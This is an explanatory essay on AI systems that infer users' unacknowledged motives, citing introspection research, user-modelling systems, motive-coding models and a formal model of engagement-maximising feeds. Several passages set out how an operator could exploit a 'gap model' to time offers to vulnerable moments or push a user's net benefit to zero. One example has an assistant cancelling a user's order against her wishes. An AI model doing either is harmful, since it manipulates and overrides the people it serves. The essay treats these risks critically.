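# Manipulation and Privacy Risks of AI Models of a User's Unacknowledged Motives

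## Motives people do not acknowledge, and what it means to model them

People often say they want one thing and then act on something else. The difference comes partly from circumstances, such as changed plans or a lack of money, and partly from *unacknowledged motives*, which drive a person's choices although the person has not noticed them or does not admit them. Shopkeepers, therapists and spouses have always guessed at such motives. AI systems can now do the same, often from fuller records. A recommender system or a personal assistant may hold both a user's own statement of a goal and a dated log of what the user then opened, bought or skipped.

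A *gap model* is a system's explicit record of where a person's words and choices diverge, and of the motive the system infers to explain the divergence. It can help the person, because an assistant that takes every instruction literally and learns nothing from what the person does will keep proposing the plan that failed last month. It can also help the *operator* (the company or individual that runs the system and decides what it optimises for) sell to the person, profile them or overrule them. How serious these risks are depends first on what a gap between words and choices can mean.

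### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in words, settings or instructions. A *revealed preference* is what an observer would infer the person wants by taking their choices at face value. A *reflective preference* is what the person would endorse after informed thought, and it may differ from both. No log or questionnaire contains a reflective preference, because it depends on what someone would think under conditions that may never occur.

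A streaming subscriber's stated and revealed preferences differ when she tells the service she wants documentaries but picks a sitcom most evenings. This doesn't mean she "really" wants sitcoms, since she may just be tired by the time she sits down. A patient's stated and reflective preferences differ when he asks for antibiotics for a cold but would drop the request on learning that they don't work against viruses. He asks because he lacks that fact, not because he has a hidden motive.

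*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review that still frames the debate on self-knowledge, illustrates how revealed and reflective preferences can differ. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, although all four pairs were identical. An observer who trusted these choices would record a clear preference for one pair, yet hardly any shopper would stand by that preference after learning that the pairs were the same. Choices are evidence of what a person wants, but they can mislead just as words can.

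### Four sources of the gap

Some people cannot put a preference into words. A tenant viewing flats knows at once which ones feel wrong and chooses consistently, but cannot say what she is responding to. The danger is that a system may mislabel her preference. If it tells her that she dislikes small rooms when low ceilings actually bother her, she has no explanation of her own to compare it with, and later recommendations will build on the mistake.

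Other people have not noticed their motive. A man may order takeaway on days when a certain colleague has belittled him, without ever having connected the two. He cannot guard against a motive he does not know about, so he is an easy target for anyone who knows about it. He is also badly placed to correct the system if it has the connection wrong.

A person may also know a motive and keep it private. For example, an employee may read about other cities because she plans to leave her husband. She learns nothing about herself from a model's inference. The inference harms her by exposing her plan, because she no longer decides who knows and when. A correct inference harms her more than a wrong one might.

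Finally, people deny motives to themselves. A father insists that the extra tuition is for his daughter's sake and would be hurt by the suggestion that his own ambition is involved. His sincere denial looks exactly like that of a father the system has misjudged. A system that treats denial as a sign of resistance can never learn that it was wrong, and the same reasoning can be used to justify ignoring his wishes.

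A log of clicks and purchases may look the same in all four cases. Asking the person helps only partly, because the answer depends on what people are able and willing to report about themselves.

### What people can report about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain a choice by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing the process that produced it. None of the stocking shoppers mentioned position, and when the interviewer raised it, virtually all of them denied that it had affected their choice. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by citing what their mothers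 used or the look of the box.

People also made the opposite error. Students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted the same effect. Both groups were apparently relying on the same mistaken theory. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they did no better, since most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect. This should worry anyone who builds a gap model, because plausible motives come to mind just as easily when they are false.

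The researchers chose trivial influences for these experiments so that nobody's self-esteem would be at stake. The findings about influences such as shelf position may therefore not extend to motives such as loneliness or ambition. According to the paper, people's reports should also be accurate when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible.

Recent work suggests that people have more insight into their own choices than the paper allowed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, which differed on nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the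 two studies on homes and 0.57 in the study on films. Decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes expected 0.44. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy were clearly worse at estimating the weights. Participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' estimates did for homes, and five times as much for films.

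So for everyday trade-offs, people seem to know things about themselves that a human onlooker with the full log does not. But accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would do well. The study also made introspection easier by giving participants the list of attributes and telling them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. It measured how much an attribute such as kitchen quality counted, but did not ask about the motive, which is the reason it counted.

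Choice blindness may be a fairly shallow effect, although experiments at first seemed to show a much deeper ignorance. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces 15 times and gave their reasons. Three times, a card trick swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some justified their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, shifted people's own ratings of faces by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when later asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3% of cases.

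Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, raise the more basic doubt that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose between photographs on a screen and saw eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps immediately, and 92% when swaps they identified afterwards are included. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not reported at the time. Participants learned about the swaps before identifying them afterwards, so they may have guessed, though false identifications were rare. In a second experiment, which used faces, participants did not report about a quarter of the swaps at either point, so some choice blindness may be real.

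Ten people in the first experiment did not report a swap while it was running. Nine of them explained that they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight had given reasons for choices they never made. *Stranger than Fiction* defines *confabulation* as answering a question without knowing the answer and without intending to deceive. These participants don't quite fit that definition, because they knew the pictures were wrong and played along. A user who doesn't correct a wrong account of their motives may also be playing along.

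### Implicit motives and the dispute over the test

Psychologists use *implicit motive* for a nonconscious need, usually for achievement, power (having an impact on others) or affiliation (close, friendly relations). They measure it from stories people write and contrast it with *explicit motives*, which people ascribe to themselves on questionnaires. *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?* (Schultheiss, 2013) describes the standard test, the Picture Story Exercise. Participants spend about five minutes writing a story for each of four to eight pictures of people in social situations, and trained coders then mark the themes. A story scores for power if a passenger tries to talk a ship's captain into giving him free passage, and for affiliation if he longs to be back with his wife and children. Coding is slow, which is one reason researchers have long tried to automate it.

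The story scores and the questionnaires hardly agree. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people and found a correlation of 0.13 after correcting for measurement error, which means the two measures share about 1.7% of their variation. For power the correlation was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, however, self-reported motives were associated with the personal goals participants had committed to, while neither was positively associated with the matching story scores. A stated goal may reflect a person's self-image more than what they find satisfying.

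Köllner and Schultheiss explain the low correlation by two separate systems, one driven by feeling and the other tied to the self-concept. On that view, a gap between what people say and what they choose is normal, and no questionnaire will close it. Sceptics can answer that a noisy measure would produce the same low correlation. The correction for measurement error should meet this objection, but Köllner and Schultheiss concede that reliability was hard to estimate from their data. Correlations in single samples ranged from −0.21 to 0.61, and some researchers take the high values to mean that people can see their own motives after all. Respondents may also know that they want power and hide it because it sounds bad. In that case, some of the gap comes from people concealing a motive they are aware of. The low correlation for power fits this idea but does not establish it, because the margins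 of error for the three motives overlap.

The story scores also seem to correlate with other things about a person, which is a better test of them. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, thirty strangers watched recordings of short, casual conversations, and their ratings of the speakers' affiliation and achievement motives correlated with implicit measures, including the picture stories. In *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace*, Brandstätter, Job and Schulze (2016) found that among 97 full-time employees, a mismatch between the affiliation motive in people's stories and the contact their jobs offered was associated with more burnout. They recruited through websites about burnout and measured everything at one time, so the link may not be causal.

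It is harder to show that the motives are really hidden. In *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality*, Stoeckart, Strick and colleagues (2018) describe their earlier experiments in which one button brought up submissive faces and another dominant ones. As participants learned which was which, those whose stories scored high for power increasingly favoured the submissive faces. The researchers assumed that these participants did not know why they were choosing as they did, but did not measure this. On balance, the stories seem to pick up something real that questionnaires miss, but a modest tendency across a group is weak evidence for a confident claim about one person's inner life.

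### Mara's entry

Mara tells the AI assistant on her phone that she is saving for a deposit on a flat. After late shifts she buys things on the same phone. The assistant's gap model has this entry for her:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What she says | She is saving for a deposit |
| What she does | She buys things on her phone |
| Circumstances | After late shifts |
| Inferred motive | Seeking comfort |
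| Confidence | 0.7 |

The savings goal is a *memory*, a stored fact drawn from what the user said, while the motive is an *inference*, a conclusion about her that she never stated. A confidence of 0.7 means that the system estimates a 70% chance that comfort is the right explanation. The remaining 30% covers more ordinary explanations. The hour after a late shift may be her only free time, or shops may time their discounts for the evening. She may even be buying things she needs and has budgeted for, in which case there is no gap to explain.

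The number also doesn't show whether Mara knows about the pattern. She may never have noticed it, or she may be well aware of it and consider it private. The entry doesn't include her reflective preference either. After some thought, she might endorse both the deposit and a small treat after a bad night.

An operator who earns a commission from shops could exploit the entry by sending her soothing offers at the end of a late shift, to prompt purchases that she would regret on reflection. If the operator keeps the entry as a profile, a few receipts become a lasting record about her emotional life that others could buy or steal. The assistant could override her by cancelling an order she has just placed, on the ground that she wants comfort rather than the coat. Or it could help her by asking, on a day off, whether she would like late-evening orders to wait until morning, and then following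 her answer.

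## How AI systems infer unstated motives, and how often they are wrong

Mara's receipts can show that she shops after late shifts, but "seeking comfort" is a guess at the reason. An AI system that profiles her can record both in the same form, with the same kind of confidence score. It is hard to say how often such guesses are right, because researchers have mostly tested easier things, such as whether users agree with statements about themselves or whether software can predict their next choice.

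### From screen activity to a claim about a person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns about people by watching them use a computer. Its *general user model* (GUM) is a list of plain-English statements about the user, each with a confidence score. The same method could be used on Mara's phone. The researchers want users to own their GUM and run it on their own machines, and they warn that other parties may try to build one without consent.

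The system first turns activity into *observations*. When the user types or clicks, it captures the screen, and a model that can read images describes what was on it and what the user did. Observations are supposed to be purely factual. One of Mara's might be that she ordered a £35 blanket at 23:10 on Tuesday, and another that her calendar showed a shift ending at 22:30.

The system then runs a privacy check. It looks up what it has already inferred about the user's sharing habits, and a language model assesses whether she would expect the new information to go into the GUM. Mara's order would probably pass this check, but a bank password should fail it.

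The language model then interprets the observations by writing out its reasoning, followed by a proposition and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1. More speculative propositions should get lower scores. In one of the paper's examples, a wedding invitation is on the screen. The proposition that the user is invited to a wedding gets 1.0, and the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4. In Mara's case, the model might give "Mara ordered a blanket after a late shift" 1.0 and "Mara shops to comfort herself" 0.4.

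To put a new proposition in context, the system searches earlier ones. It scores them by shared keywords and multiplies each score by exp(−2 × *d* × age in days), where *d* is a decay score the language model assigned when it wrote the proposition. With *d* at 0.1, a week-old proposition keeps about a quarter of its score, and with *d* at 0.5 it keeps less than a thousandth. The system also favours variety in the results, which the language model then sorts into identical, similar and unrelated propositions. For Mara, the search might bring up her savings goal and a message from last week telling a friend that her manager had shouted at her. It can't bring up the shop's late-night sale if that never appeared on her screen.

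In the last step, the language model rewrites old propositions in light of new ones. In the paper's example, one proposition was that the user periodically looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and another was that the user messaged such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The system merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised the confidence to 10. Together, the two propositions are stronger evidence of an interest in ice cream than either is alone, but "distracted" is an interpretation, and the system gave it the full score too.

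Mara's entry could arise in the same way. Another late order and the message about her manager might turn the 0.4 guess into "Mara seeks comfort by shopping after late shifts" at 0.7. The new order is good evidence of the habit but weak evidence of the reason for it. The system then only has to compare this proposition with her savings goal to produce a gap model.

### What the confidence score means

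A language model asked for a score can answer 0.7 without measuring how often its inferences are right. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to infer lasting attributes of a user from a conversation, include as many as possible, and grade each one. Scores from 0.6 to 0.89 are for attributes that the user has "clearly implied" or repeatedly hinted at. On that scale, Mara's 0.7 would describe the kind of evidence the system had. It would be a 70% chance only if someone had checked that inferences from such hints were right about 70% of the time.

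Shaikh and colleagues checked their scores by having 18 people each feed their last 200 emails into a GUM and judge 30 propositions as true or false, ten from the full system and ten from each of two cut-down versions. Participants marked 76% of the full system's propositions as correct. The figure was 73% without retrieval and 74% without retrieval or revision, so these steps made no clear difference to accuracy. They did improve the confidence scores, and participants preferred the full system's propositions in side-by-side comparisons.

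The researchers measured the quality of the confidence scores with the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better. The full system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. A system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so overall the full system's individual confidence scores did little better than a single average. The top of the scale was more informative, since participants accepted every proposition with a confidence of 10.

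In a second study, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They accepted 79% of the propositions they judged, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that answering 0.5 every time would have given. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the error to underconfidence (many true propositions had low scores), which they prefer to overconfidence. That preference is reasonable if a low score makes the system hold back, but the error means that an operator cannot read the scores as probabilities, even for ordinary facts.

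Many of the propositions were ordinary, such as a participant's employer or field of research. Others were more personal, such as "P4 is unhappy with their job", which P4 accepted. An overall accuracy of 76% or 79% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the system would be on motives alone.

The participants also decided what counted as true. This works for a fact such as who employs them, but not for a motive they have not noticed or would deny. They may also agree with a proposition that is wrong. One participant felt "validated" by a proposition about stress from unread emails. It may well have been right, but Nisbett and Wilson's students also accepted a plausible but wrong explanation of what had influenced them.

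Some errors occurred because the system had data on only part of a user's life. One GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of its recipient's interests and gave the resulting proposition fairly high confidence. Others overemphasized a hobby or a recent purchase, and the system sometimes connected unrelated propositions. If Mara's blanket was a birthday present for her sister, an assistant with access only to the receipt could likewise draw the wrong conclusion about Mara.

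### Scoring motives in written stories

Software can now do much of the coding for the Picture Story Exercise, a story-based test of implicit motives. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 85,028 sentences. On data held back from training, each person's total scores agreed with human coding at 0.85 for achievement, 0.87 for power and 0.89 for affiliation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

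Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors by the human coders. When three new coders reviewed sentences on which the software and the original coders strongly disagreed, they sided with the software in 85% of cases. The models also reproduced the results of two classic experiments in which researchers had aroused implicit motives. Software therefore looks like a serious replacement for slow human scoring.

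The results are weaker on another set of texts. Hiram Ring compared three models, including one he works on with Pang and other colleagues, on 1,358 sentences from the manual used to train human coders. In *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026), he reports that his group's model correlated with the manual's scores at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the motive. The model by Nilsson and colleagues reached 0.60 to 0.71, and the one by Brede and colleagues reached 0.59 to 0.64. Human coders are supposed to exceed 0.85 agreement on these sentences before they score research data. Only one of the nine correlations exceeded that level, although Ring notes that correlation may not be the best measure of agreement.

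By Ring's counts, Nilsson's model found 76% of the motives in the manual's scoring, and Ring's model found 79%. But about a third of the motives that Nilsson's model marked were absent from that scoring, compared with 15% for Ring's. If an operator stored every mark as a fact about the writer, the false marks would be a bigger problem than the missed motives.

These figures are consistent with the earlier agreement of 0.85 to 0.89, which was measured for whole people, because mistakes on single sentences partly cancel out when the scores are added up. The benchmark may also favour Ring's model, since he and Pang prepared it, rechecking the scores and leaving out one of the manual's coding rules. Still, the few short messages a user might send an assistant are much closer to single sentences than to a full set of stories.

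One sentence in the manual describes a laugh over an old memory of skating, when one person pushed another through the ice. The laugh then fades. The manual scores the sentence for affiliation and power. Ring's model gave both motives a probability close to 1, while Brede's detected only power. Nilsson's detected neither, though it gave affiliation a probability of 0.48, just below the cut-off.

Ring's group trained its latest model on more than 350,000 English sentences, mostly from picture stories. In *Motivational Computing* (2026), Ring reports that the model agrees well with human coders on several new data sets but has trouble with idioms, metaphors and other indirect language. He advises researchers to keep checking the scores by hand, especially for kinds of text it was not trained on.

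Chats with an assistant are likely to be that kind of text. People taking the story test respond to set pictures without knowing how their words will affect the score, whereas people in a chat write about whatever they need done. A union organiser's messages may be full of attempts to influence others because that is her job, even if her need for power is ordinary.

*Who We Are, Where We Are* (Soni, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) extended the use of Nilsson's models to social-media posts by 30 users, as part of a system for estimating well-being. A higher affiliation score lowered the system's estimate of well-being. The researchers suggest that people who write a lot about closeness may be missing it. If so, someone who enjoys company and someone who is lonely could get the same score, and an assistant would need to know more before acting on it.

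These evaluations all compare software with human coders. Even perfect agreement would not settle the older dispute over whether the test's stories reveal a hidden motive.

### Reading personality from chats and interviews

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They trained a text classifier to sort people into three levels on personality traits, and its accuracy was better than random "in multiple cases". One of the stronger results was for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, the classifier would be right 48% of the time.

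A press article on the ETH Zurich researchers' work, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), reports a higher accuracy of up to 61%, which would still mean misclassifying about two people in five. According to the article, the classifier did particularly well on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and worked best with longer chat histories.

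A trait also describes how someone tends to behave, not why. One extravert may go to a party for the company and another to meet people who can help her career. The researchers checked their predictions against a standard personality test, and such tests usually rely on what people say about themselves. A classifier that learns to reproduce those answers may let an operator get them without asking, but it has not been shown to find anything the person doesn't know.

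Even when people talk at length about their lives, a language model may not draw good inferences about them. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 autobiographical interviews and reported that their inferences were very limited. The prompts told the models to consider the speaker's language and implicit attitudes, then score each trait from 1 to 5. The models could not answer "cannot tell", so they had to give a score even when an interview held little evidence. The study did not directly test inferences about motives, but motives are no easier to check than traits.

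Errors may also follow a pattern. This is easier to see with demographic facts than with motives, because people can report their age or country. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics and asked a language model to infer age group, gender and country from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

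The averages don't show that the errors fell more heavily on some groups. The model misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of its explanations and found that it treated technical topics as a sign of a man and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. The first 5% of a user's history already contained most of the signal for gender and country, so a longer history may not correct the stereotyping.

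A system could make similar mistakes about motives. If its training had linked tired women with comfort shopping, it could have written Mara's entry after learning very little about her. Zaman and Garimella could find the pattern because they had survey answers to compare with, but there is no such list of correct answers for unacknowledged motives.

### Choices can be better evidence than instructions

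An operator might reply that it can serve people well using only their past choices, without naming a motive. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested part of this idea with lotteries. Their 267 participants chose one option from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum of money or a chance of a larger one. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. They had a reason to take care because one of the choices, made by them or by an agent, could determine their bonus.

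An agent that saw a participant's past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, compared with 71% for an agent that had only the written instructions, a small but statistically reliable difference. An agent with no information about the participant predicted 65% correctly, so most of the accuracy came from knowing what people generally choose. An agent needed only two past choices of the right kind to match the accuracy of the agent with the written instructions.

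The gap arose largely because people had trouble putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang had an AI write instructions from each participant's 13 choices, and an agent that followed them scored 73%, statistically no worse than the agent given the choices themselves. The AI's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. In a repeat of the analysis with a second AI model, that model's own instructions were no better than the participants', but it scored 74% when it followed the first model's.

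The agents were less accurate for people whose choices broke the standard rules of rational choice. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switch to the gamble when the chances of winning both prizes fall by the same proportion. Participants could show up to four inconsistencies of this kind. Each one lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by about 4 percentage points, and that of the agent with past choices by less than 3.

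The participants resemble the tenant who knows which flats feel wrong but can't explain why, so none of this requires a hidden motive. A system that treated every mismatch between instructions and choices as a sign of an unacknowledged motive would often be wrong, because the person had only written a poor description.

The results also don't justify relying on past choices for everyone. The agent given past choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which agent suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better one, which is not clearly above chance.

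The test gives choices an advantage because it checks every prediction against another choice. If a participant made the same careless mistake in both rounds, an agent that predicted it would be scored as correct. Ellis and Huang leave for future work cases where stated and revealed preferences truly diverge, for instance because people overweight immediate rewards. Mara's may be such a case. An agent could predict her next late-night order perfectly and still not know whether she would rather have saved the money.

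When a user's past choices and written instructions conflict, the AI model also affects which one an agent follows. Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information and looked at lottery pairs for which the two led to different predictions. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether an assistant prioritizes Mara's savings goal or her purchases may therefore depend partly on which model its operator has licensed.

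### Why a correct prediction leaves the motive open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They split the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function*, R, describes what a person wants by assigning a value to every possible action in every situation. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is a *policy*, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. An observer who sees π has to find a p and R such that p(R) = π.

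Suppose that the observer knows π perfectly and can predict everything the person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function still fits. For any R, one can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. Here are three pairs that account for all of Mara's purchases:

| What Mara wants | How her wants become choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | She buys things after late shifts whatever she wants |
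| Exactly the things she buys | She always picks what she wants most at that moment |
| To avoid exactly the things she buys | She always picks what she wants least |

All three lead to the same orders at the same times and the same predictions for next week. In the first row, every outcome has a value of zero and the planner is pure habit. The second row gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The third reverses the signs of both the wants and the planner in the second row, so the two changes cancel out.

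Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the third row, even though it seems absurd. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The three pairs in the table need hardly anything more, because a few short instructions are enough to build each one directly from π.

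A realistic account of Mara would be longer. It might include her wish for a home, her pleasure in small treats, and the effect of tiredness on her judgement. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore mean choosing one of the crude ones. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same length that reverses both what she wants and how she chooses.

This part of the argument is not a complete proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the language being "reasonable", and nobody has settled what that means. But their first result, that every reward function fits some planner, doesn't depend on simplicity.

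More plausible explanations can compete in the same way. Mara may value comfort and sensibly spend a little on it after a bad shift, or she may care far more about the deposit but have less self-control when she's tired. An assistant could make the same predictions from either account, but it should help her order the blanket if the first is true, and might offer to wait until morning if the second is.

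In physics, this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, points out that if two theories always make identical predictions, people can use either one. The ambiguity is also harmless for a shop that only wants to forecast Mara's orders, but it matters for an assistant that claims to act in her interest, because what the assistant should do depends on what she wants.

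To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. One example is the assumption that people judge their own interests better when they are rested. Asking Mara doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Her answer, even a denial, is more behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that she knows her motive and is willing to share it.

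People still understand each other reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that humans often reach the same judgement about when someone is being irrational, and they infer that humans must share assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many of these assumptions, and would be unlikely to suggest that Mara hates everything she buys. Inferring motives can therefore still work in practice, but the theorem shows that part of every inferred motive comes from the observer's assumptions. Even shared assumptions can be wrong, like the one Nisbett and Wilson's students held about the baby's crib.

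Some explanations become testable under the modest assumption that Mara's shopping roughly follows what she wants at the time. If she shops for comfort, she should buy less on free evenings after an easy day. If late evening is her only chance to shop, she should buy just as much on those evenings, or move her shopping to whatever free hours she has. But if her free time nearly always follows a hard late shift, the log will have too few free evenings after easy days to make this comparison. Fifty more late orders would then make the habit more certain without helping to decide between the two explanations.

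### Rare motives and false flags

When a motive is rare, even a good detector's flags are often wrong. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users buy things to relieve serious distress, and the operator has a detector for this motive. The detector flags 90% of the people who have the motive (its *sensitivity*) and passes over 90% of the people who don't (its *specificity*).

Among 10,000 users, 200 have the motive and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people. The share of flags that are correct is:

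180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 15.5%

So about 15% of the flags are right, although the operator could truthfully describe the detector as 90% accurate. About 980 people would have an entry about distress they don't feel. If the motive drove 30% of users instead, the same detector would flag 2,700 people correctly and 700 wrongly, so 79% of its flags would be right.

Raising the detector's sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, since only 17% of its flags would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99% would help much more, because it would wrongly flag only 98 people and 65% of its flags would be correct. But to measure specificity, the operator has to know who really lacks the motive, which is hard to find out when the motive is unacknowledged. The figure of 90% is therefore generous.

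Adding a second detector helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the second were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm 162 of the 180 correct flags and only 98 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 62% of the people flagged twice would have the motive. But a second detector that reads the same late-night receipts will probably make many of the same mistakes. If its mistakes were identical, it would confirm every flag, and only about 15% of the flags would be right.

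## How knowledge of the gap lets an operator profit from impulses

A seller can tolerate more false positives than a helper can. If an operator sends a soothing offer to all 1,160 people its detector flagged for distress shopping, most of the 980 it misjudged will ignore it, and an ignored offer costs almost nothing. The seller also only needs to know when Mara is likely to buy something she hadn't planned to, not whether she shops for comfort or because late evening is her only free time. Economists and computer scientists have modelled what such knowledge is worth to an operator, and when the operator profits by making the user worse off.

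### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. A platform has to interpret the same kind of behaviour when a user keeps scrolling.

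In the model, two systems control what the user does. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. *System 2* looks ahead and weighs whether the visit is worth the time. The model counts system 2's preferences as what the user actually wants, so they stand in for reflective preferences, although people can dispute whether they should count this way.

Suppose that Mara opens a feed of home-decorating videos after a late shift. Four quantities describe her visit:

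| Symbol | Meaning | Mara's value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of a video to her while she still wants more | 2 |
| W | Value of the time a video takes, if she spent it on something else | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more | 0.8 |
| p | Chance that a video triggers system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to | Varies |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

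The visit has two phases. In the first, Mara still wants more. After each video, she has had enough with probability 1 − q = 0.2, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) = 5 videos on average. Each video gives her a benefit of 2 and takes time worth 1 to her, so she gains 5 in total on average.

In the second phase, she has had enough but may not stop. If the last video triggered system 1, she watches another automatically, and this continues until a video fails to trigger it. The phase adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. They give her nothing, and each still costs her 1 in time. Adding the two phases together gives:

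Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p) = 5 − p/(1 − p)

| p | Videos watched | Net benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

When p is 5/6, the visit is worth nothing to her. If p rises any further, a user who foresees the result won't open the app, and her average session drops from ten videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of a platform abruptly delete their accounts. They also prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

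Long sessions can also be good for the user. If the platform found better videos, raising q to 0.9 while p was 0, Mara would also watch ten videos on average, but her net benefit would be 10. Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, in which case raising p may help the user up to a point and harm her beyond it.

### What an operator gains from knowing each user

A platform can push its users towards zero benefit without a gap model, by keeping the changes that lengthen sessions and undoing the ones that drive people away. But if everyone gets the same feed, the platform has to choose one value of p for users with different quitting points.

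Suppose the platform earns money from every video watched, and its other user, Tom, is like Mara except that he gets only 1.5 from each video. His gain in the first phase is 2.5, so he will put up with an average of 2.5 unwanted videos, compared with Mara's five. His quitting point is p = 5/7, or about 0.71. If both users get the same feed, the platform earns the most by staying at Tom's limit, where each watches an average of 7.5 videos and Mara keeps a net benefit of 2.5. Tom would leave if the platform went up to Mara's limit.

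An operator that knows both users' parameters can give each a separate feed and hold p just under that person's quitting point. Tom still watches about 7.5 videos, but Mara now watches almost 10. The operator gains about 2.5 videos, and Mara's net benefit falls from 2.5 to almost nothing.

The quitting point protects only people who can foresee their own behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly estimate the expected benefit of a visit. Suppose instead that Mara thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.9. She opens the app expecting six videos and a net benefit of 4, but on average she watches 14 and ends up 4 worse off than if she had not opened it. An operator that knows she makes this mistake can go well past the point at which a user with better foresight would quit.

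A gap model can help an operator find such people. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing their answers with how much they do spend. If Mara wants to watch five videos and averages nine, then p/(1 − p) is 4 and p is 0.8. This simple gap model uses one stated preference and one log, and it doesn't identify a motive. Its accuracy depends on her answer and on the assumption that the four extra videos were unwanted.

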